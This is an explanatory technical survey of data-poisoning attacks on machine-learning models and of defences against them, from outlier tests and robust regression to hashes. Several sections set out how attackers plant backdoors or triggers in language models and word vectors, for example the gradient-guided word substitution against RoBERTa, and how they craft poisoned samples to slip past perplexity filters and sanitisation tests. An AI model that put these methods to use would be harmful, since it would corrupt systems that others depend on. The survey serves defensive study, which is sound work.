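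Editing the vectors inside a model does not involve the training data. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, mention earlier attacks of this kind, which plant a backdoor by manipulating the model's weights. Checking only the dataset cannot reveal such a change, which matters to anyone who starts from a downloaded model.

### Changing which words occur together

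A word's vector depends on the texts used in training. GloVe, a widely used method for computing word vectors, starts by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of text, called a corpus. It then finds vectors that satisfy the following equation as nearly as possible for all pairs:

w(u) · c(v) + b(u) + b(v) = log C(u, v)

Here C(u, v) is the count for the words u and v, w(u) is the vector for u as a word itself, c(v) is the vector for v as a neighbour of other words, and the two b terms adjust for how common each word is. A word's final embedding is the sum of its w and c vectors.

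Because of the logarithm, raising a count from 10 to 20 adds 0.69 to the right-hand side, while raising it from 1,000 to 1,010 adds only 0.01. Someone who can add ten co-occurrences can therefore change this value much more for a rare pair of words than for a common one.

Two words also get similar vectors if they appear near the same other words, even if they seldom appear together. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) report that "terrible" was among the three words closest to "horrible" in vectors trained on Wikipedia, but ranked only 3,675th by how strongly it co-occurs with "horrible".

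They used both effects to move words on purpose. Their attacker chooses a source word and a target word, calculates which extra co-occurrences would bring the source closest to the target, and adds short sequences of words that contain those co-occurrences. They tried this on 100 random pairs of fairly common words in Wikipedia. Adding at most 1,250 sequences per pair raised the source word's median rank among the target's neighbours from 192,073rd to 2nd. An attacker who planned with only a random tenth of the articles did just as well.

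One such change can affect every system that uses the vectors. Some search engines, for example, expand a query with the words whose vectors are nearest to it. Schuster and colleagues gave made-up words vectors close to those of terms such as "iOS" and added one of these words to a résumé, where it could pass for a social-media handle. When the search engine added one neighbouring word to each query, the median rank of such a résumé in a search for the term rose from 88th to 1st.

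Most of this work concerns added text. In an appendix, Schuster and colleagues also let the attacker replace words in existing sentences with random ones. For the three word pairs they tried, such as "war" and "peace", this made almost no difference to the similarity estimated from the counts. But they compared adding text alone with adding and replacing together, so the test does not show what an attacker could do only by editing existing sentences. They also studied only word vectors that stay the same in every context, whereas current language models compute a new representation of each word from its context.

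### Finding words that have the wanted effect

An attacker can alter an image by following the gradient in small steps, but in text the gradient may lead to a point in the space of word vectors that corresponds to no word.

Wallace and colleagues altered training text by replacing one word at a time. They wanted a classifier of film reviews to treat any sentence that mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. They started with negative sentences about the film, labelled them positive, and then replaced words until nothing of the title remained. For each replacement, they estimated how one training step on the changed sentence would affect the classifier's answers about the film. They used the gradient to shortlist the words whose vectors lay furthest in the direction that would make those answers more positive, and then tested each word.

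They added 50 of these sentences to a training set of 67,439 and trained RoBERTa, a standard language model, on it. Of 100 negative test sentences that mentioned the film, the model classified 49 as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%. In a version where the 50 added sentences contained the film's title, the attack succeeded every time, but a search for the title would have found those sentences.

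The attack was weaker on models that generate text. With 150 added sentences, nearly 20% of what a language model wrote about the "Apple iPhone" was negative. With a similar number, a German–English model translated "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" in just over 40% of cases.

These samples are injected and not clean-label. One of them ends with "is a big fat waste of time" and is labeled "positive", so anyone who read it would see that something was wrong. Much of the attack's effect also comes from the false label. The 49% is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker could achieve by rewording existing reviews and keeping their true labels, which would probably be harder.

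### Measuring fluency

Many of the sentences this search produces are hardly English. One begins "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice". Changes are easier to see in a short review than in a photograph, because the review has only a few words and each change replaces a whole word, while a change to a photograph can be spread in small amounts over thousands of pixels.

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the perplexity of a text of n words is

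(1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

where the p's are those probabilities. For four words with probabilities of 1/10, 1/20, 1/10 and 1/20, the perplexity is 14. If the attacker replaces the last one with a word that has a probability of 1/10,000, it rises to 67. In a text of 100 words, however, the same replacement raises the perplexity by only 6%, assuming that it leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged. A score for the whole text is thus much better at finding a short, garbled sentence than a long document with one odd word.

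Even with short sentences, ranking by perplexity found only some of the samples that Wallace and colleagues had added. They used the language model GPT-2 to rank 6,970 training sentences. The 622 with the highest perplexity included 18 of the 50 added sentences, averaged over three trigger phrases. A random 622 would have included four or five. The ranking missed the others partly because real reviewers also write strange sentences, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites".

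An attacker can also design text to evade this check. On a collection of tweets, Schuster and colleagues found that a perplexity filter that removed 80% of their original attack sequences also removed 20% of the genuine text. They then built new sequences from groups of words that already occurred in the tweets. To remove 80% of these, the filter would have to discard 70% of the genuine text. Even after a filter had discarded the highest-perplexity half of the corpus, the attacker's made-up word was typically the second-closest neighbour of its target.

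### Edits to language-model training data

An attacker no longer has to write fluent edits by hand. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to change a single fact in a summary, such as a name or a date, while keeping the length and wording close to the original. They then used the altered summaries to train models that summarise documents. In this training, the document supplies the features and the summary is the label, so changing only the summaries is a label attack in the terms used here. But the experiment still tests whether anyone could find a single fluent edit in a training set.

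Fluency doesn't help here, so they looked for samples with an unusually large estimated influence on the trained model. They took the most influential 20% and used a second model to check whether each summary followed from its document. When 10% of the samples were altered, the top 20% for BART-Large, one of nine models they tested, contained 81% of the summaries with a changed fact. Yet they report that the complete procedure found 90% of these summaries. The second step checks only the top 20%, so the 90% presumably refers to the changed summaries that reached it. If so, the procedure found about 73% overall.

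The second step works because the unaltered document contradicts the altered summary. If the attacker had changed the same fact in both, there would be no contradiction to find. The first step also has a weakness. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the altered samples evenly over high, medium and low influence, the reported detection rate, averaged over all models and types of edit, fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

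Infusion, a method Rosser and colleagues published in 2026, is closer to the image attacks. It selects existing training samples and changes them slightly, using the influence functions that Koh and Liang applied to pictures of dogs and fish. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), it changed behaviour reliably only in image models; in language models, its effect was weaker and faded as training went on.

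However, edits that are openly about a subject can have a measurable effect. *Small edits, large models* (2026) finds that 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers, who did not intend an attack, shifted the behaviour of language models on the topics of the edits. Someone who noticed the change in behaviour would know which articles to read, which is not the case with Infusion's edits. Altered text is not always so easy to trace or remove. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some of it kept its effect through all 11 data-level defences they tested.

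### What counts as small in a table

Each column in a table has its own unit, so researchers often divide every column by its standard deviation before training. A perturbation budget of 0.1 then allows each value to change by up to a tenth of its column's standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of $14,000, each income can change by up to $1,400.

Some values within such a budget are still impossible. Suppose a loan record lists an age of 24, an income of $30,000, one late payment, a $9,000 loan, a loan-to-income ratio of 0.30, and "rents" under housing.

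- Every column has a valid range. An age of −2 or an interest rate of 400% would fail the simplest check.
- The number of late payments has to be a whole number, so the smallest possible change is from one to zero or two, which may be more than the budget allows.
- Housing is a category. Software usually stores it as a row of zeros and a single one, such as (1, 0, 0) for "rents". An attack that treats these as ordinary numbers might produce (0.9, 0.1, 0), which does not describe any borrower.
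- Some columns follow from others. If the attacker raises the income to $32,000, the ratio has to become 0.28, and a program that recalculates it will notice if it does not.

Other columns are correlated but not tied by a formula. Suppose age and years of employment have a correlation of 0.9, and both are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker raises both by 0.5, their sum moves by 1, which is about half of its standard deviation of 1.95. If the attacker raises years of employment by 0.5 and lowers age by 0.5, their difference also moves by 1, but this is 2.2 times its standard deviation of 0.45, and the altered record may describe someone who started work as a child. Both changes are within a limit of 0.5 per column, and checking one column at a time would not distinguish them.

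These constraints help the defender because an attacker has to satisfy all of them, whereas a change to a pixel has to satisfy only the first. They do not prevent an attack on columns that vary freely, such as income.

### Ten loans and a fitted line

The loan example has so far involved classification, but in regression the model predicts a number, called the target, which takes the place of the label. Suppose the lender uses a person's income to predict how much they will borrow, with both in thousands of dollars. There are two past borrowers at each of the incomes 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. One of each pair borrowed 1 more than a fifth of their income, and the other borrowed 1 less. The line that minimises the sum of squared errors has a slope of exactly 0.2, and every loan lies 1 above or below it.

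An attacker now changes the incomes of four borrowers by 8 and leaves the amounts they borrowed alone.

| Amount borrowed | Income before | Income after | Distance from the original line, after the change | Distance from the new line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 28 | 0.6 below | 0.1 above |
| 7 | 30 | 38 | 0.6 below | 0.5 below |
| 9 | 50 | 42 | 0.6 above | 0.5 above |
| 11 | 60 | 52 | 0.6 above | 0.1 below |

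The slope rises from 0.2 to 0.259. The lender now predicts a loan of 13.2 instead of 12 for someone with an income of 60, and 2.8 instead of 4 for someone with an income of 20.

Each altered loan crosses the original line and ends up closer to it than before. Even a lender who still had that line would find the altered loans less suspicious than the genuine ones, which all lie 1 away from it. The attack needs several altered loans, because altering only the loan of 5 would raise the slope to just 0.216. A change of $8,000 is small only relative to the scatter of the data, and anyone who checked the record against the borrower's payslip would see it at once.

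### TRIM, Huber and SEVER

Early attacks on regression used much more extreme points. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues described one that takes plausible samples, pushes each feature to one end of its valid range, and sets the target to whichever extreme is further from the model's prediction. The same researchers proposed a defence called TRIM that looks for such points, which lie far from the fitted line. TRIM fits a model, keeps a fixed number of samples with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats.

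TRIM fails on the ten loans above. If the lender sets it to discard two loans, and it starts from the line fitted to all ten, it discards the two with an income of 40. Both are genuine, but they lie 1 away from that line, while all the others are within 0.5 of it. One is above the line and the other below, so removing them leaves the slope at 0.259.

In an ordinary fit, a sample twice as far from the line pulls on it twice as hard. Huber's 1964 method keeps every sample but stops the pull from growing beyond a chosen threshold distance. For the ten loans, any threshold between 0.5 and 1 limits only the same two genuine loans. Their pulls cancel each other, so the slope again stays at 0.259.

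SEVER scores samples by their gradients instead of their errors, because a group of samples that all push the model the same way should stand out. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, gives each sample an outlier score for how far its gradient lies along that direction, and removes the samples with the highest scores. Among the ten loans, the two highest scores also belong to genuine loans.

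All three methods measure how badly each sample fits a model that the altered samples have already helped to train. If there are enough altered samples, the model fits them well and fits the genuine ones poorly.

### Trading damage for stealth

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested this on real data in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their attacker has more freedom than one who slightly alters features, because the attack changes the points' target values as well as their features. The study describes the attack as adding points to the training set, but in the appendix's procedure the points start as copies of training samples and replace existing ones, so the dataset stays the same size. The results show how well the defences handle points close to genuine data, but they probably overstate what feature changes alone would achieve.

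The attacker chooses points that maximise

α × (the model's error) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. To measure the risk, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take the line fitted to clean data and draw one parallel line above it and one below, each at the typical distance of a genuine sample. They calculate the attacker's average squared distance from each of these two lines and multiply the results. The risk is lowest when the points lie on one of the parallel lines, where they are about as far from the fitted line as ordinary samples are. They also rescale the error and the risk, since otherwise one of them would swamp the other.

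They argue that an attacker might prefer many inconspicuous points to a few extreme ones because factories and other sites often buy all their sensors from a few suppliers. Someone who finds a flaw in one device can then exploit it in many others with little extra effort.

They used four datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training samples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Interest rates on loans | 3,361 | 88 |
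| Heart Disease | Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston Housing | House prices | 253 | 13 |
| Appliances | Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

The attacker's share of the data ranged from zero to 45%. Without a defence, the error of linear models rose with α, so stealthier attacks did less damage. Against the most damaging attack, some defences helped only while the attacker's points made up less than about 15% of the data. Against the stealthiest attack, most defences left the model with a larger error than having no defence. Huber's method did poorly on every dataset except Appliances. Small neural networks were no easier to protect than linear models, and on the Loan data they were generally harder.

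A defence that discards good data can be worse than no defence. In one artificial example, TRIM removed several genuine points and none of the attacker's, which left the fitted line further from the correct one than the attack alone had.

However, the way Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set up the defences may exaggerate this. They tested attacks on up to 45% of the data, so they used "strong defenses that reject 40% of the input points". When the attacker controls only 5%, such a defence must discard a lot of genuine data even if it finds every bad point. They also report each result as a percentage change from the undefended model's error. The stealthiest attack does the least damage, so a defence has little to repair, and discarding genuine data can easily increase the error more than removing the bad points reduces it.

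The setting is only part of the explanation. In another artificial example, TRIM was given the exact number of points the attacker had added, which a real defender would not know, but it still began to miss some of them once they made up about 24% of the data. This fits what happened to the ten loans, where the altered samples pulled the line towards themselves.

None of these defences checks whether a record makes sense. The attack clips each value to its valid range, but this can leave counts fractional and related columns inconsistent. In tables with counts or related columns, a simple validity check might catch points that TRIM and SEVER miss. An attacker who knew about the check could try to satisfy it, but the attack would then do less damage.

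### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence of their own, called BayesClean. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. The square of this standard deviation is

σ² = (noise in the data) + (uncertainty about the model)

and BayesClean estimates both parts from the training set. It accepts samples whose targets are close to the prediction, flags those further away for inspection, and rejects those beyond a wider limit.

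BayesClean's main advantage over TRIM is that the defender does not have to guess how many samples are bad, because it discards whatever falls outside the band instead of a preset number of samples. The band also adapts to the attack. Points that do not follow the pattern of the genuine data increase the estimated noise, which widens the band and makes the defence less likely to discard genuine samples.

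In the experiments, BayesClean was about as good as the other defences when the attacker controlled little of the data. It was better than most once the attacker's share exceeded 20–30%, including against stealthy attacks. It also worked to some extent for neural networks, although it filters the data with a linear model. But some of the networks had larger errors with BayesClean than with no defence.

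Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used a very narrow band in these experiments, setting the inner limit at half a standard deviation and removing the flagged samples along with the rejected ones. If the genuine data follow a bell curve, only 38% lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so BayesClean would discard most of a clean dataset. (The formula in the paper compares absolute values, so it does not describe exactly this band.) A straight line can still be fitted well after such a loss when there are thousands of samples and few features. The loss might be too great for a lender who has only a few hundred records or needs the unusual cases.

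The other defence that did well at high shares was DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items). It looks for the training samples that most influence errors in a small set of samples that the defender knows to be clean. It did badly on the Boston Housing data, where it had only eight trusted samples.

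## Trusted copies and outlier tests on the raw data

TRIM, SEVER and BayesClean test each sample against the others in the same suspect dataset. Comparing a sample with its own original is far more reliable and needs no statistics, but it requires a record of the original.

### Comparing files by hash

Someone with a complete trusted copy of a dataset can simply train on that copy. Large image collections often have no such copy, because storing and redistributing other people's pictures raises problems of cost, privacy and copyright. A list of hashes can serve as the trusted reference instead.

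A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with that number. The publisher computes a hash for each sample when collecting the data. Anyone who later downloads the samples recomputes the hashes and discards every file whose hash differs from the published one.

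Changing one pixel by one step out of 255 changes an image's hash as much as replacing the whole image would. Making smaller changes therefore doesn't help an attacker get past a hash check, although it helps against every statistical test below.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) builds on hash trees, which combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole dataset. If that hash no longer matches the original, someone who has both trees can find a changed sample among 50,000 by following the mismatch down 16 levels. The paper notes that such a scheme proves which data a developer used for training, but not that the data were free of manipulation.

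Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. When Carlini and colleagues began their study of web-scale datasets, only two of the ten, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes. Neither had an official download tool, and only one of the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset verified the hashes.

More seriously, files change for innocent reasons. A website may compress its pictures again, crop them or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A user would therefore have to discard the other 1.8 million, 62% of the pictures still available, or accept them without any assurance that the changes were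 innocent.

An alternative is a perceptual hash, which tolerates compression because it gives similar values to pictures that look similar. Carlini and colleagues reject it because an attacker could design a harmful picture to have the right perceptual hash. An attacker who alters existing samples might not need to design for this, since an altered sample already looks like its original.

Tables have a milder version of this problem. If one program saves an income as 30000 and another saves it as 30000.0, the hashes differ although the income is the same. The publisher can avoid this by setting a standard number format before computing the hashes. A standard format doesn't help with a recompressed picture, because the compression changed the pixels.

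Some datasets never had a clean original. A web crawl records whatever is on each page that day, including any content that has already been altered, and a sensor with a compromised chip produces false readings from the start.

### What official guidance recommends

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on this. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that publishers attach a cryptographic hash to every raw item, and that users check the hashes on download and discard any item that fails. It also recommends that publishers periodically download the data they list and remove or review anything that has changed.

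For data an organisation already holds, the agencies recommend that the creator digitally sign the original and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. A signature is more useful than a hash against an insider because it identifies who vouched for a change as well as revealing that the file has changed. If someone permanently resizes, crops or flips an image, the database should store the result as a new entry and document the change. Every legitimate version then has its own record, which deals with the re-encoding problem inside the organisation. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

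The agencies acknowledge that none of this works for web crawls, which have no original version to hash. For these, they suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to change many sites at once. They advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. They also acknowledge that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers but affect what a model learns are harder to defend against.

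In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also recommends that providers publish hashes and downloaders verify them, but it calls this a basic integrity check. For targeted attacks, which it describes as "notoriously challenging to defend against", it suggests combining access controls, sanitisation and records of where the data came from.

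Both documents recommend removing anomalous samples before training. NIST is more explicit about the limits of this, noting in its discussion of backdoors that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners treat slow changes in the data as a sign of ordinary drift and abrupt, dramatic ones as a sign of an attack. This rule would not help against a targeted attack that barely affects overall accuracy.

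### Five outlier scores

Without hashes or originals, a defender has to look for samples that seem out of place. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, selected five tests to represent the main approaches. Each test gives every sample an outlier score, and the defender discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores. In the table, x is the sample, μ is the centroid of its class and μ′ is the centroid of the other class.

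| Test | Outlier score | What gives a sample a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | ‖x − μ‖ | It is far from the average of its class, in any direction |
| Slab | The size of (μ − μ′) · (x − μ), ignoring its sign | It is far from the average of its class along the line between the two centroids |
| Neighbour distance | Distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour | Few other samples are like it |
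| Subspace | Distance from x to the main subspace | It combines values in an unusual way |
| Training loss | Loss on x of a model trained on the whole dataset | The model fits it badly |

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced the slab test, which measures how far each sample lies from its class centroid along the line between the two class centroids and removes samples that are too far away. The test ignores variation in every other direction, on the assumption that this line matters most for telling the classes apart.

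The main subspace consists of the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. Age and years of employment, for example, usually rise together, so a young borrower with a long career would be far from the main subspace. Koh and colleagues kept enough directions to leave out only 5% of the variation, measured in squared distances. They used the fifth-nearest neighbour for the neighbour test.

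In the practical versions of these tests, the defender computes the centroids, neighbours, subspace and model from the suspect dataset, so the altered samples influence the scores, as they do with TRIM.

### Testing the 1,000-feature example

In this example, every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker lowered all of them by 0.1 in 20% of class A's samples. This moved A's centroid from 0.05 to 0.03 in every feature.

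The squared distance between a genuine sample and A's true centroid is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1 each, so the distance is about √1,000, or 31.6. For an altered sample, each term averages 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so the distance is about √1,010, or 31.8. But a defender has only the shifted centroid. An altered sample is on average 0.08 from this centroid in every feature instead of 0.1, so the distance is about √1,006.4, or 31.7. The distances of genuine samples vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a difference of 0.1 barely helps to identify altered samples. Discarding the farthest 5% of the class catches about 6% of the altered samples, compared with 5% for a random choice.

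The slab test does better because it measures distance only along the line between the centroids. Here, that means comparing a sample's total with that of its class centroid, which is now 1,000 × 0.03 = 30. Genuine samples of A have an average total of 50, which is 20 from the centroid's total, or 0.6 standard deviations. Altered samples average −50, which is 80 away, or 2.5 standard deviations. When it also removes 5% of the class, this test catches about 23% of the altered samples.

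The slab test's catch rate is close to the maximum. If 20% of the class is altered and the defender discards only 5%, no test can catch more than 25% of the altered samples. Of every 50 samples that the slab test discards, about 47 are altered, compared with about 13 for the distance test. If the defender discarded 20% of the class, the slab test would catch about 68% of the altered samples, and the distance test only 23%.

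Even so, discarding 5% undoes little of the damage. The attack moved the boundary on the total from 0 to −10. The slab test would bring it back to about −7, and the distance test only to −9.9.

The training-loss test does slightly better than the slab test if the loss measures how far a sample lies on the wrong side of the boundary. About 90% of the altered samples have totals below −10, so the trained classifier assigns them to B although their label is A. Nearly all the samples with the highest losses are altered.

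The other two tests don't help here. Two genuine samples of A are typically √2,000, or 44.7, apart, while a genuine and an altered one are √2,010, or 44.8, apart, so the neighbour distances hardly change. The subspace test is even less suitable because it doesn't measure movement within the main subspace. The data vary most along the line between the two classes, so the main subspace includes this line, and the attacker moved the samples along it.

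Suppose a different attacker raises the first 500 features by 0.1 and lowers the other 500 by 0.1, again in 20% of A's samples. Each feature changes by as much as before, but the totals stay the same on average. The boundary rotates by about 11 degrees instead of shifting, and the overall error rate rises only from 5.7% to 6.1%. This is more like a targeted attack, because it changes the answer on particular samples. For example, if a sample's first 500 features add up to 30 and the rest to −40, the original classifier assigns it to B, but the new one assigns it to A.

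| Share of altered samples caught by discarding 5% of class A | All features lowered | Half raised, half lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 5% |
| Centroid distance | 6% | 6% |
| Slab | 23% | 7% |
| Training loss | 25% | 1% |

The slab test loses nearly all its advantage because the samples have moved mostly at right angles to the line it measures along. The loss test does worse than chance because the model fits the altered samples unusually well. The new boundary has rotated to suit them, and they now lie further inside A's side than the genuine samples do (2.1 standard deviations on average, against 1.5).

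The distance test covers all 1,000 directions at once, so natural variation in 999 of them hides a movement in the remaining one. The slab and loss tests avoid this problem by examining a single direction, but an attacker who knows which one can move samples in a different direction, where these tests can't detect the change.

### Small changes to photographs

Each CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8 steps out of 255 is 0.031 per feature. Changing every feature by this much moves a photograph a Euclidean distance of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7.

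Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on this scale. A typical picture is therefore about 0.25 × √3,072, or 13.9, from the average picture, and two pictures chosen at random are about 20 apart. The largest change within the budget is about a twelfth of that distance. A slightly different camera setting might brighten a whole picture by 8 steps, which would move it exactly as far as this largest change.

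If the change is unrelated to how the picture already differs from the average, it raises the distance only from 13.9 to 14.0. This increase is even harder to detect than the one in the 1,000-feature example, because photographs vary much more in their distance from the average. Neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together, so a dull grey picture can lie much closer to the average than a high-contrast one, and a difference of 0.1 is too small to stand out from this variation.

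The slab test has a different problem with photographs. The line between the average dog and the average fish reflects things like the colour of grass and water, and a neural network does not classify pictures by their position on this line. The raw pixel values also don't show which directions matter in the network's learned representation. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) makes the related point that samples with similar inputs can produce very different gradients. Two pictures that are very close by a distance test's measure can therefore push the model in different directions during training.

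### Are injected samples easier to spot?

One might expect outlier tests to work better against injected samples than against altered ones, because an injected sample need not resemble any genuine one. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that they do, at least when the attacker does not account for such tests.

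Their attacker chose samples to damage a linear classifier as much as possible, and only had to keep each feature within its valid range. In an illustration with two features, the most damaging sample lay at the edge of that range, well away from the genuine samples with the same label. Extreme values had also done the most damage in the early attacks on regression.

In the neighbour test, the defender measured how far each new sample was from a small set of trusted samples. In one experiment, a classifier trained on 200 messages separated spam from genuine email. Adding 40 malicious messages raised its error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the neighbour test, the error was 11.4% regardless of the number of malicious messages. In another experiment, the classifier distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Adding 20% malicious samples raised its error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the neighbour test reduced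 it to 7.0%.

The same filter was less effective when the attacker only changed labels. On the email data, with 20% of the labels flipped, it lowered the error from 18.0% to 14.9%. Paudice and colleagues explain that such samples are, on average, closer to the genuine ones. Their features are unchanged, which makes them a better guide than the extreme points to altered samples, whose features are nearly genuine. However, a false label puts a sample in the wrong class, where it may look out of place, while an altered sample keeps its true label.

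Koh and colleagues then studied an attacker who plans for the tests. They trained linear classifiers after the attacker had added 3% to the training data, and applied each of the five tests in turn. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised the error whichever test the defender used. On Enron, a collection of emails for spam detection, the error rose from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, it rose from 12% to 29%.

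| Data | Samples added | Did the attacker plan for outlier tests? | Error on clean data | Error after attack and outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (Paudice and colleagues) | 20% | No | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s (Paudice and colleagues) | 20% | No | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| Enron (Koh and colleagues) | 3% | Yes | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (Koh and colleagues) | 3% | Yes | 12% | 29% |

These attacks succeed because outlier tests are designed for errors that occur independently. A typing mistake or a faulty reading usually produces one odd sample with nothing similar nearby. An attacker can place several samples close together so that none looks isolated. A group also has more influence than a single sample. The main subspace may tilt to include the group, and fitting it reduces the total training loss more than fitting one sample would, so the subspace scores and training losses of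 its samples both fall.

Centroid distance and the slab test are harder to fool this way, because 3% of the data cannot move a centroid very far. But they only limit how far from the centroid a sample can be. An attacker can keep every sample just within the limit and move them all in the same direction. Genuine samples equally far out lie in many different directions, so their effects largely cancel.

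Koh and colleagues also examined which tests helped. Without a limit on centroid distance, an attacker could have changed the model as much as they liked. The slab test reduced the damage by a few percentage points. The attacks would have been just as effective without the subspace and neighbour tests, even though the neighbour test had worked so well for Paudice and colleagues.

The two studies also differ in where they looked for a sample's neighbours. Paudice and colleagues looked among trusted samples, so clustered malicious samples could not have made one another look normal. Koh and colleagues looked in the mixed dataset. A small trusted set may therefore make the neighbour test considerably stronger than it was in the Enron and IMDB experiments. Paudice and colleagues warn that their method depends on the trusted set, because an attacker who can tamper with it can also mislead the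 outlier test.

Steinhardt and colleagues measured how much a trusted reference helps. They gave one defender the true class centroids, which no real defender would know exactly, and had another defender estimate them from the mixed data. Both used the centroid-distance and slab tests. On the handwritten ones and sevens, with 30% malicious data, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4% when the defender knew the true centroids. They also calculated an approximate upper limit of 7% on the error from any attack of this kind. When the defender estimated the centroids, the attacker shifted the estimates and raised the error to 40%.

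The effect is similar but smaller in the 1,000-feature example. If the defender discards 20% of class A, the slab test catches 68% of the altered samples using the shifted centroid, and would catch 86% using the true one. Keeping a few thousand verified samples just for computing centroids could therefore be worthwhile, even if they are too few to train on.

An outlier test can fail even when the defender has a trusted reference. On IMDB, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error from 12% to 23% by adding 3% malicious data, even though the defender knew the true centroids. They attribute this to the large number of features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker more ways to cause damage while staying near the centroid. IMDB has 89,527 features and only 25,000 training reviews. The handwritten digits, which were much harder to attack, have 784 features and 13,007 training images.

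So injected samples are easier to spot only when the attacker is careless. However, these experiments do not show that altered samples would do as much damage. In both later studies, the attacker could choose each sample's label and place the sample anywhere the tests allowed, whereas an altered sample has to keep its label and stay near its original. Koh and colleagues also considered only automatic tests. They note that an injected film review might consist of word counts that match no grammatical sentence, which a human reader would notice.

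They also acknowledge that a defender can delete duplicates if the malicious samples are copies of one another, but they answer that the attacker can make the copies slightly different. The guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends searching for near-duplicates as well, which might catch such a group if its members are still close enough together. This search would not help against altered samples, because each comes from a different original.

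### Added and replaced data

Statisticians have studied tampered data since the 1960s, and they distinguish between adding samples and replacing them. In Huber's contamination model, a share η of the dataset comes from a source the attacker chooses, and the rest is an ordinary random sample. In the strong contamination model, the attacker sees all the genuine samples, then replaces a share η of them with anything. Altering samples is a restricted case of the second model, since the attacker chooses which samples to change and replaces the originals with the altered versions.

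Removing the originals can matter more than adding false data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give an extreme example. Suppose one value makes up 5% of the data, no other value occurs twice, and the repeated value is known to be the average. Anyone with untampered data can find the average by looking for the repeated value. An attacker who can replace 5% of the samples can erase every copy, and then nothing in the data reveals the average. An attacker who can only add samples might insert decoys but could not remove the true value.

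*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) proves that any class of distributions that can be learned from clean data can also be learned when an attacker adds samples, but not always when an attacker removes them. A guarantee that covers only added samples therefore may not hold for altered ones. In practice, small changes are much less harmful than removal, because an altered photograph still contains nearly everything in the original.

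The same theory explains why removing distant samples is a weak defence when there are many features. In the 1,000-feature example, genuine samples of A are about 31.6 from their centroid, so a distance test has to accept samples that far away. An attacker who can replace 20% of the class with anything could put all the replacements 31.6 from the centroid in the same direction. The centroid would then move by 20% of 31.6, or 6.3, which is twice the original distance between the two classes. The replacements would be only 25.3 from the new centroid and the genuine samples about 32.2, so the distance test would discard genuine samples first.

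In general, this error is about η√d, where d is the number of features. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that until 2016, the error of every known fast method of estimating an average from tampered data grew with the number of features, as it does when a defender discards distant samples and averages the rest. The other known methods had running times that grew exponentially. The underlying difficulty, according to Diakonikolas and Kane, is that with many features it is impossible to identify the outliers one by one, even when together they move the average a long way.

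The methods that overcame this test the samples as a group. If a set of tampered samples moves the centroid far in some direction, it must also increase the variance in that direction, because the class now contains two groups with different averages. So if the variance is normal in every direction, the centroid must be close to the true one. The defender can therefore find the direction with the greatest variance, remove or down-weight the samples that contribute most to it, and repeat until no direction stands out. SEVER does the same with the samples' gradients. The remaining error depends on the share of tampered samples but not on the number of features.

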